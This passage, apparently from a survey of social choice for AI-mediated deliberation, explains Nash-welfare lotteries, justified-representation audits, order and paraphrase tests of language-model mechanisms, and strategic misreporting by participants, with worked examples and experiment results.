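To find a lottery that nobody can block, Blair and Larson maximise its Nash welfare, the product of the participants' expected utilities. This product falls sharply when any one participant's expected utility is close to zero, so a lottery with high Nash welfare gives everyone some expected utility.

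If X has probability x, participants 1 and 2 each have an expected utility of 0.1 + 0.8x, and participant 3 has 0.9 − 0.8x. The product (0.1 + 0.8x)² × (0.9 − 0.8x) is greatest when 2(0.9 − 0.8x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, so x = 1.7/2.4, or about 0.71. The expected utilities are then about 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Participant 3 can no longer block, because her third would give her only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. Participants 1 and 2 can't block either, because their two-thirds would give them each only 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

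The lottery would be in the core with any probability of X from 0.625 to 0.75, and maximising Nash welfare selects one point in that range.

The lottery can also choose a compromise. Suppose participants 1 and 2 have utilities of 0.5 for X, 0.4 for a compromise Z and 0.1 for Y, while participant 3 has utilities of 0.1 for X, 0.4 for Z and 0.5 for Y. The lottery that maximizes Nash welfare then always chooses Z. Without Z, it would choose X three-quarters of the time.

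### Why no coalition can block the Nash lottery

Blair and Larson rely on earlier work for the proof that a lottery with the greatest Nash welfare is always in the core. The proof is short. Let p be that lottery and q any other. Suppose the group moves a tiny share t of the probability from p to q. Participant i's expected utility then changes by a fraction t × (Uᵢ(q)/Uᵢ(p) − 1). When changes are tiny, the product changes by approximately the sum of these fractions, which is

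t × (the sum of all n ratios Uᵢ(q)/Uᵢ(p) − n).

The ratios add up to at most n. If they added up to more, a small enough move from p towards q would increase the product, but p already has the greatest product.

Suppose a coalition S could block p with q. Every member's ratio would have to be at least n/|S|, and at least one member's would have to be higher. The coalition's ratios would therefore add up to more than |S| × n/|S| = n. The other participants' ratios can't be negative, so the total would also be more than n, which is a contradiction.

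In the example, switching entirely to X would give the ratios 1.35, 1.35 and 0.3, and switching to Y would give 0.15, 0.15 and 2.7. Both sets add up to 3. Participant 3 would need a ratio of more than 3 to block alone, but the most she can get is 2.7.

The condition that the ratios add up to at most n is called proportional fairness. Researchers first proposed it for controlling data rates in communication networks, according to *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions* (2022), and later applied it to voting.

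Because the proof uses only ratios, it doesn't matter if one participant's utilities are all a tenth of another's. This is an advantage over Process 1, where one rater could change the slate by doubling all his scores. The proof also works for any non-negative scores, not just probabilities, provided that everyone's expected utility under p is above zero. An organiser could therefore calculate the same kind of lottery from participants' own ratings of a list of drafts.

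### From the lottery to the next word

Blair and Larson then turn the lottery into a rule for writing one token at a time. At each point in the tree, the rule takes each possible next token and adds up the lottery's probabilities for all the complete statements that continue with it. It then picks the next token at random, with probability proportional to these sums.

Suppose the lottery gives "raise the tax" a probability of 0.5, "raise the limit" 0.2 and "wait" 0.3. The first word is "raise" with probability 0.7 and "wait" with probability 0.3. After "raise the", the next word is "tax" with probability 0.5/0.7 and "limit" with probability 0.2/0.7. The chance of writing "raise the tax" is therefore 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5, the same as in the lottery.

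This works for every tree (Theorem 1). The total in each step cancels against the total in the next, so multiplying the step probabilities gives the lottery's probability for the complete statement. The word-by-word rule therefore keeps the lottery's ex-ante core guarantee.

However, the theorem doesn't save any work. The rule needs the totals for every branch, so someone has to calculate the whole lottery before the model writes its first word. By then, drawing a complete statement from the list would be just as fair.

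### Statements outside the tree

Standard optimisation methods can find the best lottery quickly relative to the number of statements, by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the expected utilities. But the number of statements grows exponentially with their length. With three branches at each point, a tree of 50-token statements contains 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, statements.

Blair and Larson tested the core on a tree with three branches and a depth of four, which had only 81 statements. They used random vectors for the participants and tokens, and no language model. For each lottery, they calculated the largest factor by which some coalition could improve every member's expected utility using its own share of the probability. A factor above 1 means that a coalition can block. In the example above, always choosing X has a factor of 3, because participant 3 could raise their expected utility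 from 0.1 to 0.3.

The Nash lottery stayed at 1 however polarised the participants were. As polarisation increased, the statement with the highest total utility became very easy to block, and a lottery that gave all 81 statements equal probability became steadily easier to block. This confirms that the calculation matches the theorem, but it doesn't test how well a language model represents people.

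For longer texts, Blair and Larson propose adding several tokens at a time. With blocks of five tokens and three options for each block, a 50-token statement takes ten steps and the tree has 59,049 statements. The lottery is in the core of this smaller tree, so a coalition can object only with statements in that tree. They compare this to an election, where voters judge the result against the candidates who ran, not everyone who could have run.

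Theorem 2 shows how much Nash welfare can be lost by using a smaller tree. Suppose two participants both have a utility of 0.9 for one statement and 0.01 for another, and the smaller tree contains only the second. The Nash welfare falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, although the lottery still satisfies the axiom. More extreme utilities can make the loss arbitrarily large. Adding statements cannot reduce the best possible Nash welfare, so an organiser with more computing time can keep enlarging the tree. But the guarantee has the same weakness as JR on the library's short list, where the slate passed because nobody had thought of the reading room.

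### Is a likely text a welcome one?

One problem with using probability as utility is that a statement's length affects its utility, regardless of what people want. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a ten-token statement has a utility of about 0.001, roughly a trillion times that of a 50-token statement. A lottery based on these utilities would strongly favour short texts, even if participants agreed with the longer ones just as much. Blair and Larson avoid this in their experiments by averaging over tokens, but their core theorem uses the full product of the token probabilities.

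Another problem is that different wordings of one idea have to share its probability. In the example with X and Y, suppose the models for participants 1 and 2 still write a version of X 90 per cent of the time, but split this equally among nine wordings. Each wording has a utility of 0.1 for them, the same as Y. Participant 3's model still gives Y a probability of 0.9. Participants 1 and 2 then have an expected utility of 0.1 under every possible lottery, so the product is greatest when Y always wins. The majority loses all its influence because its opinion can be phrased in more ways. Ratings would not have this problem, since a participant can give all nine wordings the same high score.

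Blair and Larson used a dataset on abortion, collected by Fish and colleagues, to test whether a model's probabilities match people's real ratings. Each of 42 people had written an opinion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, received the person's opinion and calculated how likely each statement was as a paraphrase of it, averaged over tokens. Blair and Larson compared how these scores and the person's ratings ranked the five statements. The correlation increased when the model received more of the opinion, but they call it "still somewhat low" even with the full text.

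They also checked whether a prompt changes the model's probabilities at the right words. For a person who favours stricter gun laws, they compared a sentence calling for "more strict" background checks with the same sentence calling for "less strict" ones. The prompt's effect differed most at the altered word, as it did in their examples about food, place and time of day. The test was easy, since the words before the altered one are identical in both sentences and can't show any difference. The measure also ignores the direction of the difference, so it shows that the prompt affects probabilities at the relevant word, but not that it makes the right word more likely.

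Research suggests that embeddings can reflect wording more than opinion. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, had GPT-4o rewrite real opinions in two ways, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once keeping most of the wording but reversing the opinion. Four standard embedding models placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original in only 6 to 48 per cent of 875 cases, although they did better than chance on ordinary discussion data. Training one model on such pairs raised its score from 48 to 80 per cent. Embeddings and token probabilities are different measures, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But a language model that has just read someone's opinion may also assign high probability to that person's phrases when they appear in an argument the person rejects.

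A more general difficulty is that the core's guarantee covers only what the utilities measure. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a different core, in which coalitions care about their influence on decisions instead of their expected rewards. A lottery that maximises the Nash welfare of the rewards can fall outside this second core.

### After the draw

Even with perfect utilities, the guarantee no longer holds once the lottery draws a statement. In the example, X wins 71 per cent of the time, and participant 3 then gets a text she values at 0.1. The other 29 per cent of the time, two of the three participants are in that position. If the organiser publishes only the drawn text, readers will not see the other camp's share of the probability.

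Game theorists therefore distinguish agreements that are stable before an uncertain event from those that are stable afterwards. The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) calls these the ex-ante and ex-post cores. Publishing the single statement with the greatest Nash welfare doesn't solve the problem. In the example that statement is X, with a product of 0.081 compared with 0.009 for Y, and participant 3 can block it. Fain, Munagala and Shah show that, for public goods that can't be divided, the outcome with the greatest Nash welfare can be far from the core.

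An ex-ante guarantee is more useful to a group that draws many statements over time, since each camp's luck then tends to even out. It offers only weak protection for a one-off joint declaration. Blair and Larson say that until researchers understand their methods better, groups should treat the outputs as material for discussion and not as binding decisions.

### Searching for the best worst case

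For groups that need a single statement, Blair and Larson replace the lottery with a search for the statement with the highest egalitarian welfare, which is the utility of the participant who likes it least. In the energy example, this is the diverse portfolio, with an egalitarian welfare of 0.56. No other statement has one above 0.20.

The search has no core guarantee, and Blair and Larson say they obtained no theoretical guarantee for single statements. Egalitarian welfare is also unrelated to proportionality. If 99 people have a utility of 0.5 for one text and the hundredth has 0.1, the search would rank a text that all 100 value at 0.11 higher.

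The tree is too large to search completely, so they use two shortcuts:

- **Finite lookahead** examines every continuation up to a few tokens ahead, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats.
- **Beam search** keeps a fixed number of promising partial texts. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps only those with the highest egalitarian welfare so far.

Looking ahead matters because a search that considers only the next word tends to produce cautious wording. It may avoid a word that one participant dislikes, even if the following words would qualify it and make the sentence acceptable to everyone. After both searches, a language model repairs unfinished or repetitive endings, so the final text may differ slightly from the one the search selected.

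### Results against the Habermas Machine

The main experiment used three questions from the Habermas Machine's dataset, with four or five participants each. The questions were about democracy, Britain's ties to Europe and eating animals. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new statements and simulated the participants. Blair and Larson ran each method three times per question.

They measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model gave the tokens an average (geometric mean) probability of a quarter. A statement's score is its highest perplexity across the participants' models, so lower is better.

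| Method | Democracy | Europe | Animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, four partial texts | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead, four tokens | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine steps, run with prompts | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

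Beam search had the best score on all three questions. Lookahead came second on average, although choosing the best of four drafts beat it on the question about animals. In a single run with the 41 participants from Bowling Green, beam search scored 3.29, the best of four drafts 6.17 and the prompted Habermas Machine 14.08.

The comparison favours the search methods, because they optimise nearly the same quantity that the experiment measures, using the same model. The original Habermas Machine was designed to win its participants' votes. A different model wrote its statements, which Blair and Larson give as a possible reason for its high perplexity. No human participants rated any of the new statements.

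The texts also give reason to doubt that low perplexity means even the least satisfied participant would agree with a statement. One of beam search's low-perplexity statements begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". Of the five participants whose views it is supposed to represent, one had written that we are, and another had said yes when comparing the present with earlier periods. The original Habermas Machine's statement was also pessimistic.

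A second experiment reduces dependence on one model. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, wrote statements for five questions with fewer than five participants each. Gemma and Llama both calculated perplexities, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six statements on each participant's behalf. The last column shows the average of the worst rank any participant gave, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) |
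|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search, four partial texts | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead, three tokens | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine steps, five drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the best did better than both searches on all three measures. Beam search beat the best of five drafts when Gemma was the judge but lost to it when Llama was, which suggests that some of its advantage came from fitting Gemma's probabilities. Lookahead came last when GPT-4.1 was the judge, behind even the Habermas Machine. Widening the beam from four partial texts to eight made the results worse, raising Gemma perplexity from 7.84 to 12.56, probably because scores for unfinished texts poorly predict how good the finished ones will be.

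### Who controls the agenda?

Blair and Larson work token by token because they object to the other methods in this field. When people can write freely, organisers no longer decide which options are on the ballot. But if a model is then prompted to write the fairest statement, the model determines what "fairest" means, which trade-offs to make and which parts of people's opinions to emphasise. Blair and Larson call this a new form of agenda control. They say that the Habermas Machine adds fairness only afterwards, through a vote on finished texts, and that Fish and colleagues assume the model actually maximises the objective in its prompt.

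The second criticism is accurate for the exact theorem about BJR, but less so for the abortion survey, where a program formed the groups and compared the drafts. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also removed the theory's assumption that queries are answered exactly. Their bounds for approximate queries limit how much support a coalition can lose through the model's choices, whatever the reasons for them.

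The bounds still leave the model discretion. If several statements with different emphases have enough supporters to qualify, the model can return any of them, so it could consistently favor one side's framing without violating the bounds.

Blair and Larson's lottery handles part of the problem better. It applies the fairness objective through an explicit calculation, so no model has to interpret a word like "fair", and anyone with the list of statements and utilities can check the result. But models still supply both the statements and the utilities. The reference model's choice of tokens determines which statements can win, and by Theorem 2 the loss from a missing statement can be arbitrarily large. The participants' models determine how much each statement is worth to each person. A biased reference model could leave out a minority's best argument, and the lottery would still be in the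 core of the remaining tree.

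## Checking a mechanism from the outside

Most organisers can't verify what a theorem assumes about a model, but they can check what the mechanism produces. An auditor who has the finished slate and the participants' ratings can test the slate for JR without knowing whether a model or a person wrote it. She can also rerun the mechanism with the same opinions in a different order and see whether the result changes. Tessler and colleagues argue that AI mediators also need interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a model, to continuously monitor whether the model follows democratic principles. Outside checks don't require access to the inside of the model, but they cover only the cases the auditor tries.

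### Auditing a finished slate

The auditor needs the slate, a pool of other statements, and every participant's rating of each statement. For each statement in the pool and each rating threshold, she counts the participants who rate that statement at or above the threshold but rate everything on the slate below it. If any count reaches n/k, the slate violates JR. This repeats the check for approval ballots at every rating level.

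Suppose six participants share a slate of two statements, A and B, so a group of three can claim one place on it. The pool contains one other statement, C.

| Participant | Highest rating for A or B | Rating for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |

At a threshold of 6, only participant 1 counts, and at 5, only participant 2 does. At 4, participants 2, 3 and 4 all count, so the slate fails. If participant 2 had given her favourite on the slate a 4 instead of a 3, no count would exceed two and the slate would pass. As in the library example, one wrong rating can reverse the result.

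If the ratings are right, a violation proves that the guarantee failed, and the auditor can name both the statement and the people who would prefer it. Finding no violation shows only that the guarantee holds for the statements in the pool. Adding statements to the pool can reveal new violations but never removes one, so the auditor can keep adding rejected drafts, statements from a rival method or suggestions from critics. High average satisfaction can't replace this test, as the abortion survey showed. For a single statement, the auditor can calculate the critical epsilon instead.

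### When each participant has one statement

BJR matches each participant to one statement, so a mechanism that publishes its matching is easy to audit. The auditor uses each participant's rating of their matched statement in place of their highest rating, then counts as before. The auditor also adds the slate's own statements to the pool, because some participants may prefer a statement matched to others. The auditor leaves the slate's statements out when checking the version of the axiom that Fish and colleagues describe for slates without repeated statements.

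Without a published matching, the audit is harder. A slate satisfies BJR if at least one balanced matching withstands every objection, and there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to divide 100 people equally among five statements. Suppose participant 2 in the example does rate her favourite 4, so the slate satisfies JR. Participants 1, 2, 5 and 6 like A best and rate B 0, while participants 3 and 4 like B best. A can represent only three people, so one of its four supporters has to move to B. If participant 2 moves, she and participants 3 and 4 can block the slate with C. If participant 5 moves, no coalition of three can block it. The auditor therefore can't reject the slate just because one matching fails.

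A violation of JR does settle the matter, because every slate that satisfies BJR also satisfies JR.

### Questions for an expert panel

In a deliberative poll, members of the public discuss an issue in small groups and then put questions to a panel of experts. There is time for only a few questions, which a moderator usually chooses. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited these choices in twelve sessions run by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Eight were from a US event on democratic reform, and four were from international forums on AI chatbots and AI agents, held with Meta. Each session had between 48 and 293 submitted questions, of which 7 to 11 were chosen.

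Nobody had rated the questions, so De and colleagues estimated utilities from embeddings. A participant's utility for a question is its similarity to the question she submitted, and her utility for a slate is her highest utility for any question on it. They also considered summing her utilities for all the questions on the slate, but then almost any slate satisfied justified representation (JR).

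The auditor needs to test only n similarity thresholds, which are the values that the participants get from the slate. Similarity can take any value, but a coalition loses members only when the threshold falls below one of these n values. The simpler of the paper's two algorithms counts the coalition's members at each of these thresholds for each of the m questions in the pool, which takes time proportional to mn².

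The faster algorithm sorts the participants and lowers the threshold in a single pass for each question. A participant joins the coalition when the threshold falls below her utility for that question, and leaves for good when it falls below her utility for the slate. This takes time proportional to mn log n. With 293 participants and 293 questions, that is roughly 700,000 steps instead of 25 million. Computers can handle either number, but the saving helps when a moderator wants to compare hundreds of slates.

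Both algorithms return a JR value, which is the size of the largest blocking coalition divided by n/k. A value below 1 means the slate satisfies JR. Lower values are better, although the paper twice calls the best value the "highest". In the table of six participants, the value is 3/3 = 1, so the slate violates JR.

De and colleagues compared the moderators' slates with random choices and with slates from two other methods. Integer programming, an optimisation method, selected submitted questions to minimise the largest blocking coalition. GPT-4o read all the submitted questions and wrote new ones to summarise them. Its prompt asked for specific, concise questions but didn't mention proportionality. The model wrote 100 slates per session, with the submitted questions in a different random order each time.

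| Slate | Mean JR value | Range across sessions | Sessions at 1 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, average of 100 | 1.25 | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 |
| Moderator | 1.10 | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 | 0.82 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 |
| Integer program | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 |

The moderators' slates failed justified representation (JR) in half of the sessions and did worse than the average random slate in three. In the worst case, a group of 27 of the 293 participants was large enough to claim a place on the slate, and about 60 shared an alternative to the moderator's slate, according to the similarity measure. But the moderators weren't trying to minimise the size of such groups, and may have chosen questions because they were clear or because the experts could answer them.

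The paper's conclusion that the model's slates consistently did better than the moderators' holds for the best of 100 slates, but not for the average one. The average GPT-4o slate did worse than the moderator's in two sessions, negligibly in one (0.751 against 0.738) and substantially in the other (1.05 against 0.827). An organiser who runs the model once can't count on an improvement, because much of the gain comes from generating many slates and using the audit to choose one.

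GPT-4o's new questions had little advantage over the participants' own. The integer program, which selected from participants' questions, beat GPT-4o's best slate in six sessions, tied in three and lost in three. In each loss, its largest blocking coalition had one more person than that of GPT-4o's best slate. In one of these losses, a slate of participants' questions that the program had chosen using a different embedding model scored 0.393, as low as GPT-4o's best. The program did not find this slate with the original embeddings, perhaps because it rounded thresholds to steps of 0.01. De and colleagues add that participants may trust a slate of their own questions more, but that the model's questions are better written and quicker to produce in large sessions.

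### What similarity leaves out

The results depend on similarity being a good measure of what people want to hear. De and colleagues tested three embedding models on pairs of questions from the website Quora that people had labelled as duplicates or not. A duplicate pair scored higher than a non-duplicate pair about 87 per cent of the time. This shows that the embeddings can identify questions with the same meaning, but not that they can predict which other questions a participant would value. For example, someone who asked about the cost of voting machines might value a question about fraud more than one about other costs.

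De and colleagues also audited the integer program's slates with embedding models other than the one used to choose them. All the slates still satisfied JR, but some values changed considerably, in one case from 0.286 to 0.857. The finding that these slates satisfy JR therefore seems more reliable than the exact values.

The audit also counts each submitted question as one voter, so people who submitted nothing have no influence on it. It tests only for JR, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that JR can leave most of a slate unconstrained. De and colleagues suggest that future work audit for BJR.

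### Anonymity and neutrality

Anonymity and neutrality concern whether a mechanism treats its inputs alike, whereas JR concerns what a group receives. When the inputs are written opinions, anonymity means that the outcome doesn't depend on who gave which opinion or on the order in which they are listed. With more than two options, neutrality means that renaming the options only renames the outcome. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the definitions for randomised rules fit them better. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025), the probability of each option is the outcome that must stay the same.

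In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose treating a whole AI system as a social choice function. Auditors could then check whether its behaviour satisfies axioms like these, regardless of how it works internally.

An explicit formula can have both properties by construction. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three language models debate a multiple-choice question and each states a probability for every answer. The paper's method, Conformal Social Choice, then averages the probabilities for each answer. If the models give an answer 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 whichever model gave which number. The average is anonymous because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum.

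Anonymity requires equal weights. If the first model's weight were 0.5 and the others' 0.25 each, the result would be 0.45, and swapping the first and third models' numbers would lower it to 0.325. *Differential Voting* (2026) uses the same argument for a formula that trains models on people's comparisons. The formula is anonymous because it averages terms of the same form, one for each comparison.

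To prove neutrality, Wang and colleagues also assume that if someone relabels the answers, each model's probabilities move with the labels. Real models may not behave this way. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between identical portfolios, and all but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option to some degree. If every model gives 0.6 to whichever of two identical answers comes first, the average is also 0.6, so the system as a whole isn't neutral even though the formula is.

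The anonymity proof likewise covers only the averaging. In later rounds, each model receives a summary of the others' answers before it outputs its probabilities, and the order of that summary could affect them. Similarly, the Habermas Machine's Schulze rule counts every ballot equally, but its writing model receives the opinions as a list, with no guarantee that it gives the first and last equal weight.

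### Changing the order

A permutation test looks for such effects without access to the model:

1. Run the mechanism many times on the same opinions in the same order, to measure how much its output varies by chance.
2. Run it equally often with the opinions in a different order, or with the names attached to them exchanged.
3. Compare the outputs, for example by having participants rate them. If they differ more between the two sets of runs than chance would explain, the mechanism isn't anonymous.

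To test neutrality, the auditor changes the order of the options. A single changed result proves a violation only if the mechanism always returns the same output for the same input. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because 100 opinions have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, too many to try, and a small effect may take many runs to detect.

Several studies have found order effects, though not always in the same direction:

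- *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles were most similar to the first article. The second and third positions did not differ significantly.
- *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) gave a model answers from five other models to combine. In the example it reports, the result was more accurate when the stronger models' answers came last, which suggests that later answers had more influence.
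- *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reconstructed each speaker's contribution from a summary of the debate and compared it with what the speaker had said. How well a summary covered a speaker depended partly on when she spoke, and the size of the effect varied with the method of summarising.

Models that rank options can show even larger effects, like gpt-5-mini's near-reversal of the reading order in Chooi and Gölz's simulations.

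These studies used articles, debates and answers to test questions, so the effects may differ for short opinions from a citizens' panel. An organiser can't fix the problem by moving minority opinions to a favoured position, because that position seems to depend on the model and the task. Instructions may not help either. In the parliamentary study, adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on order bias in any model.

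### What shuffling can and can't restore

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) lists changing the order of the inputs among the proposed remedies for positional bias. If the organiser shuffles the opinions at random before each run, all orders are equally likely, whatever order the original list was in. Swapping two people's places on that list therefore doesn't change the probability of any statement, which is what anonymity requires of a randomised rule. This holds however strong the model's order bias is, as long as the prompt contains no names or other identifying labels.

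Shuffling the opinions treats everyone alike before the draw, but someone still comes first in each run. As with the lottery over statements, the result can therefore be unfair. Take an extreme case in which a model uses only the first ten of 100 opinions. After a random shuffle, everyone has a 10 per cent chance of being among those ten, so the mechanism is anonymous in distribution. But a coalition of 20 people, large enough to claim one of five places, has nobody among the first ten in about 9.5 per cent of runs, and the statement can then ignore it.

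Repeating the process helps more when the output is a number. If a model gives 0.6 to whichever of two identical options comes first, asking it in both orders and averaging gives each option 0.5. For a group of five, an organiser could average over all 120 orders of the opinions, which would restore anonymity exactly if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Texts can't be averaged this way, but an organiser can generate drafts from many different orders and let an explicit rule choose among them. For example, De and colleagues chose the best-of-100 slates in their audit from slates written after different shuffles. The organiser should keep a record of the orders used so that others can repeat the run.

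### Changing the words

A paraphrase test checks whether a participant's way of writing puts her at a disadvantage. Shuffling doesn't help if the disadvantage occurs in every position, and anonymity doesn't help because it places no requirement on what happens when the text itself changes. The auditor rewrites one participant's opinion, for example in plainer language or at half the length, and asks her to confirm that it still expresses her view. The auditor then runs the mechanism several times with each version, and the participant rates the results without knowing which version produced them. A consistent difference in her ratings shows that the mechanism responds to style as well as opinion.

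The evidence on wording and length is more limited than the evidence on order, at least for group statements, but it justifies testing for both. In the study of news summaries, models tended to adopt the first article's vocabulary and argument structure, so position and style can reinforce each other. GPT-4o overrated short, generic statements in the work on PROSE, and Blair, Procaccia and Tambe found that embeddings can reflect wording more than opinion. An audit based on embeddings, like that of De and colleagues, may have the same weakness, so auditors should apply paraphrase tests to it too.

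Having a model judge the results would be cheaper than asking people, but the model can introduce its own bias. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared models' judgements of opinion summaries with the judgements of people who had first written down their own views. For models without special training, the correlation was at most 0.4 for each of the four qualities judged, which included how well a summary represented the person's opinion and how neutral it was. An auditor can use such a model to search for suspicious cases, but needs the participants' own ratings to confirm them.

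## Participants who write strategically

A paraphrase test checks whether a participant's style accidentally changes the result, but participants can also choose their words to steer it. Someone who expects the model to produce a middle position might state a more extreme view than she holds. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes participants are sincere, and that if they misrepresent their opinions, the resulting statement could fail to reflect the group's real common ground.

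### Three axioms about incentives

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can get an outcome she truly prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. A misreport that gets her such an outcome is a manipulation.

Monotonicity requires that a winning statement still win if some participants move it up their rankings and change nothing else. Instant run-off violates this, so extra support can make a winning statement lose.

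| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |

C has the fewest first places, so it drops out, and A then beats B 11 to 6. If the two people in the last row move A to first place, B drops out instead. B's four remaining supporters go to C, which beats A 9 to 8.

The Schulze rule is monotone, because moving the winner up can only strengthen the chains of victories that start from it and weaken those that lead to it. Process 1 is monotone too, if its queries are exact and it breaks ties consistently. When someone raises her rating of a statement on the slate, the process picks that statement in the same round as before or an earlier one.

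Participation requires that taking part never leave someone worse off than staying away. Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule violates this for some groups when there are four or more options. The Schulze rule is Condorcet-consistent, so it violates participation too.

Process 1 can violate participation as well. Suppose the slate has two places, two participants give statement A a rating of 5, and two others give statement C a 5. Both of A's supporters and one of C's also give a bland statement, D, a 2. All other ratings are 0, so the slate is A and C. Now suppose a fifth person joins who gives A a 1 and everything else a 0. The first statement must now suit three people instead of two, so the process compares each statement's third-highest rating. This is 1 for A, 0 for C and 2 for D, so D goes on the slate. The two people left are the newcomer and one of C's supporters.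 No statement has a rating above 0 from both of them, so any statement can fill the other place. If C fills it, the newcomer's joining has removed A, the only statement she liked, from the slate.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Strategyproofness is almost unattainable for rules that choose one winner from a list. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated by Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, shows that participants can manipulate any rule for three or more options that

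- always picks exactly one winner,
- never picks an option if everyone ranks some other option above it, and
- has no dictator, whose first choice always wins.

The theorem also assumes that participants may submit any ranking and that the rule uses no randomness. It shows that at least one profile allows successful manipulation, but not how common such profiles are or how easily a participant could recognise one.

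The final vote in the Habermas Machine, where members rank four statements, meets these conditions once the organiser adds a fixed tie-breaking rule. The busy road example shows how manipulation can work. A wins there, and two of the nine neighbours rank the drafts B, C, A. If both put C first instead, C beats each rival 5 to 4, and they get their second choice instead of their last. If only one of them does this, A and C tie, which is still better for her than a certain win for A.

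Vote by veto has the same weakness. Suppose two people take turns deleting one of three statements. The first person ranks them x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, x, z. If each honestly deletes the remaining statement they like least, the first deletes z, the second deletes x, and y wins. But the first person can make x win by deleting its main rival, y, and leaving the second person to delete z.

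There are ways around the theorem. With only two options, such as the winning initial and revised statements, honest voting is always best under majority rule. With more options, the organiser can draw a participant at random and publish her favourite. Nobody then gains by misstating her first choice, because her ballot counts only if she is drawn. But this method never picks a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In the earlier lottery example with a compromise Z, all three participants value Z at 0.4, but this method would give two of them an expected utility of about 0.37 and the third about 0.23.

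### Steering Process 1

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Process 1, which returns a slate, but participants can manipulate Process 1 too. In the four-participant example, participant 1 rates A 4 and B 5, and the process matches her to A if everyone is honest. Suppose she writes as though she rejects A, so the model estimates her utility for it as 0. The second-highest utility is now 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the process picks B first and matches participants 1 and 3 to it. Participant 1 gets 5 instead of 4. No statement suits both participants 2 and 4, so at least one of them gets 0, whereas honest reports would have given them 4 and 2.

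The manipulation could backfire if participant 1 misjudged the others. If participant 3 rated B only 1, the process would pick C first, for participants 3 and 4. Participants 1 and 2 would then appear to agree on nothing, and participant 1 could end up with a statement she rates 0.

A smaller lie is safer. If she lowers her rating of A to 2, she still gets B when participant 3 rates B at 3. When he rates B at 1, she gets A, as she would have with an honest rating. Mild exaggeration may therefore be a bigger problem in practice than outright rejection, and it is harder to detect.

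### What honest coalitions keep

Theorem 2 still holds when people misreport, but it guarantees BJR for the preferences they express, not their true ones. Even so, a coalition can block on its members' true utilities only if at least one of them misreported. Whether a coalition can block a slate depends only on its own members' utilities, the slate and the matching. If all the members reported honestly and could block on their true utilities, they could also block on the expressed ones, which the theorem rules out.

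Participant 2 in the example has no such protection, because one person is too few to be entitled to a place on the slate. Honest participants can lose a great deal even when the slate satisfies BJR.

The same argument applies to the ex-ante core, as the earlier lottery over X and Y shows. The Nash lottery gives Y, participant 3's preferred text, a probability of about 0.29. If she writes so that her model assigns 0 to X and 1 to Y, instead of 0.1 and 0.9, that probability rises to 0.375 and her true expected utility rises from about 0.33 to 0.40. The expected utility of participants 1 and 2 falls to 0.6, exactly what they could secure with their own two-thirds of the probability, so the lottery is at the edge of the core and she cannot push it any further.

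The argument also applies to the proportional veto core if the distribution of statements, D, is fixed in advance. In every case, it assumes that the queries return correct answers about the honest participants.

### More ways to misreport, and less certainty about the effect

A participant who ranks four statements has 24 possible ballots, whereas one who writes a paragraph has practically unlimited choices. Unlike a ballot, her text in the Habermas Machine influences which drafts the model writes, as well as how the model predicts she would rank them. She could exaggerate, describe an acceptable compromise as unacceptable, or leave out what she would concede. If the model can infer any ranking she describes, she can also convey any false ranking in words.

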